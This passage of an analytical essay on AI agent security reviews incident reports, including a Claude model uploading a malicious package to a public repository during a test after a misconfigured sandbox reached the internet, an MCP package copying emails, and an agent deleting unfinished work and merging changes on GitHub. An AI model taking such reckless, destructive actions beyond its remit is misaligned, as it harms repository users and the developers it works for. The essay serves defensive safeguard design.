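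### A harmful package from an agent in a test

In the third case, the agent, Claude Mythos 5, itself uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers this and three other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, concluding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in these four cases.

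Isolation from the internet should have been the main safeguard, but it failed because of the configuration mistake. A working network block would have stopped the upload regardless of the model's assumptions. Before each test, testers could try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and start only if the attempt failed. They could also use a separate machine to monitor outgoing traffic and end the test if any appeared.

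Agents in ordinary use often need internet access, so isolation alone can't secure them. A coding agent, for example, might have a legitimate reason to publish a package. The runtime could require a person to approve publication, but the model also needs to recognise that its actions have real consequences.

The repository's users needed different protection, such as reviewing new packages before installing them. This would help whether a package came from an agent in a test or a human attacker, since both can do the same damage.

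### What case reports cannot show

A case report can explain how a failure happened, but it is weak evidence of how often similar failures occur, because people rarely write reports about MCP servers that update normally or agents that read a malicious issue and ignore it. CrowdStrike had released rules for named pipes by the same method four times before the outage without causing a crash.

It is hard to judge safeguards from incident reports alone. Suppose ten companies report attacks through MCP servers, and none of them used a sandbox. If 95% of all companies run their servers without one, nine or ten of the victims would probably lack a sandbox even if sandboxes had no effect. Measuring the effect would also require knowing how many companies with and without sandboxes had no incident.

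Some failures are easier to discover than others. The CrowdStrike crash was obvious, and anyone could read the line in `postmark-mcp` that copied emails because npm distributed the code. If the operator of a remote email server had added the same line, users could not have inspected it, and the copying might have continued for much longer. Public cases may therefore make local packages seem more dangerous than remote servers because researchers can examine the packages' code.

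Reports also vary in quality. AAIF's *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (2026) summarises a talk by Cecilia Liu, a product manager at Docker. In one story, an engineer installs an MCP server without review, and three weeks later the security team finds that the company's code and API keys have leaked. In the other, a developer asks an agent to tidy a code repository, and the agent deletes unfinished work. The summary gives no company names or dates, so readers cannot check the stories or establish what caused the damage.

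The proposed remedies also need testing. Liu recommends a gateway with a list of approved servers, a log of every call and a sandbox around the agent. In the second story, a sandbox could have protected unfinished work on the developer's computer. But the agent also merged proposed changes and closed issues on GitHub, which restricting access to local files would not have prevented. Stopping that would have required narrower account permissions or approval for each action.

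The more detailed reports have a similar weakness, because they infer what safeguards would probably have done. A length check would almost certainly have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, since the error was simple. It is less certain that a user would have noticed the extra line in `postmark-mcp` or refused the agent's final call to GitHub, since people often approve such requests without reading them. To find out, marketplaces and runtime developers would need to record successful updates and harmless calls as well as failures, and compare users who had a safeguard with similar users who did not.
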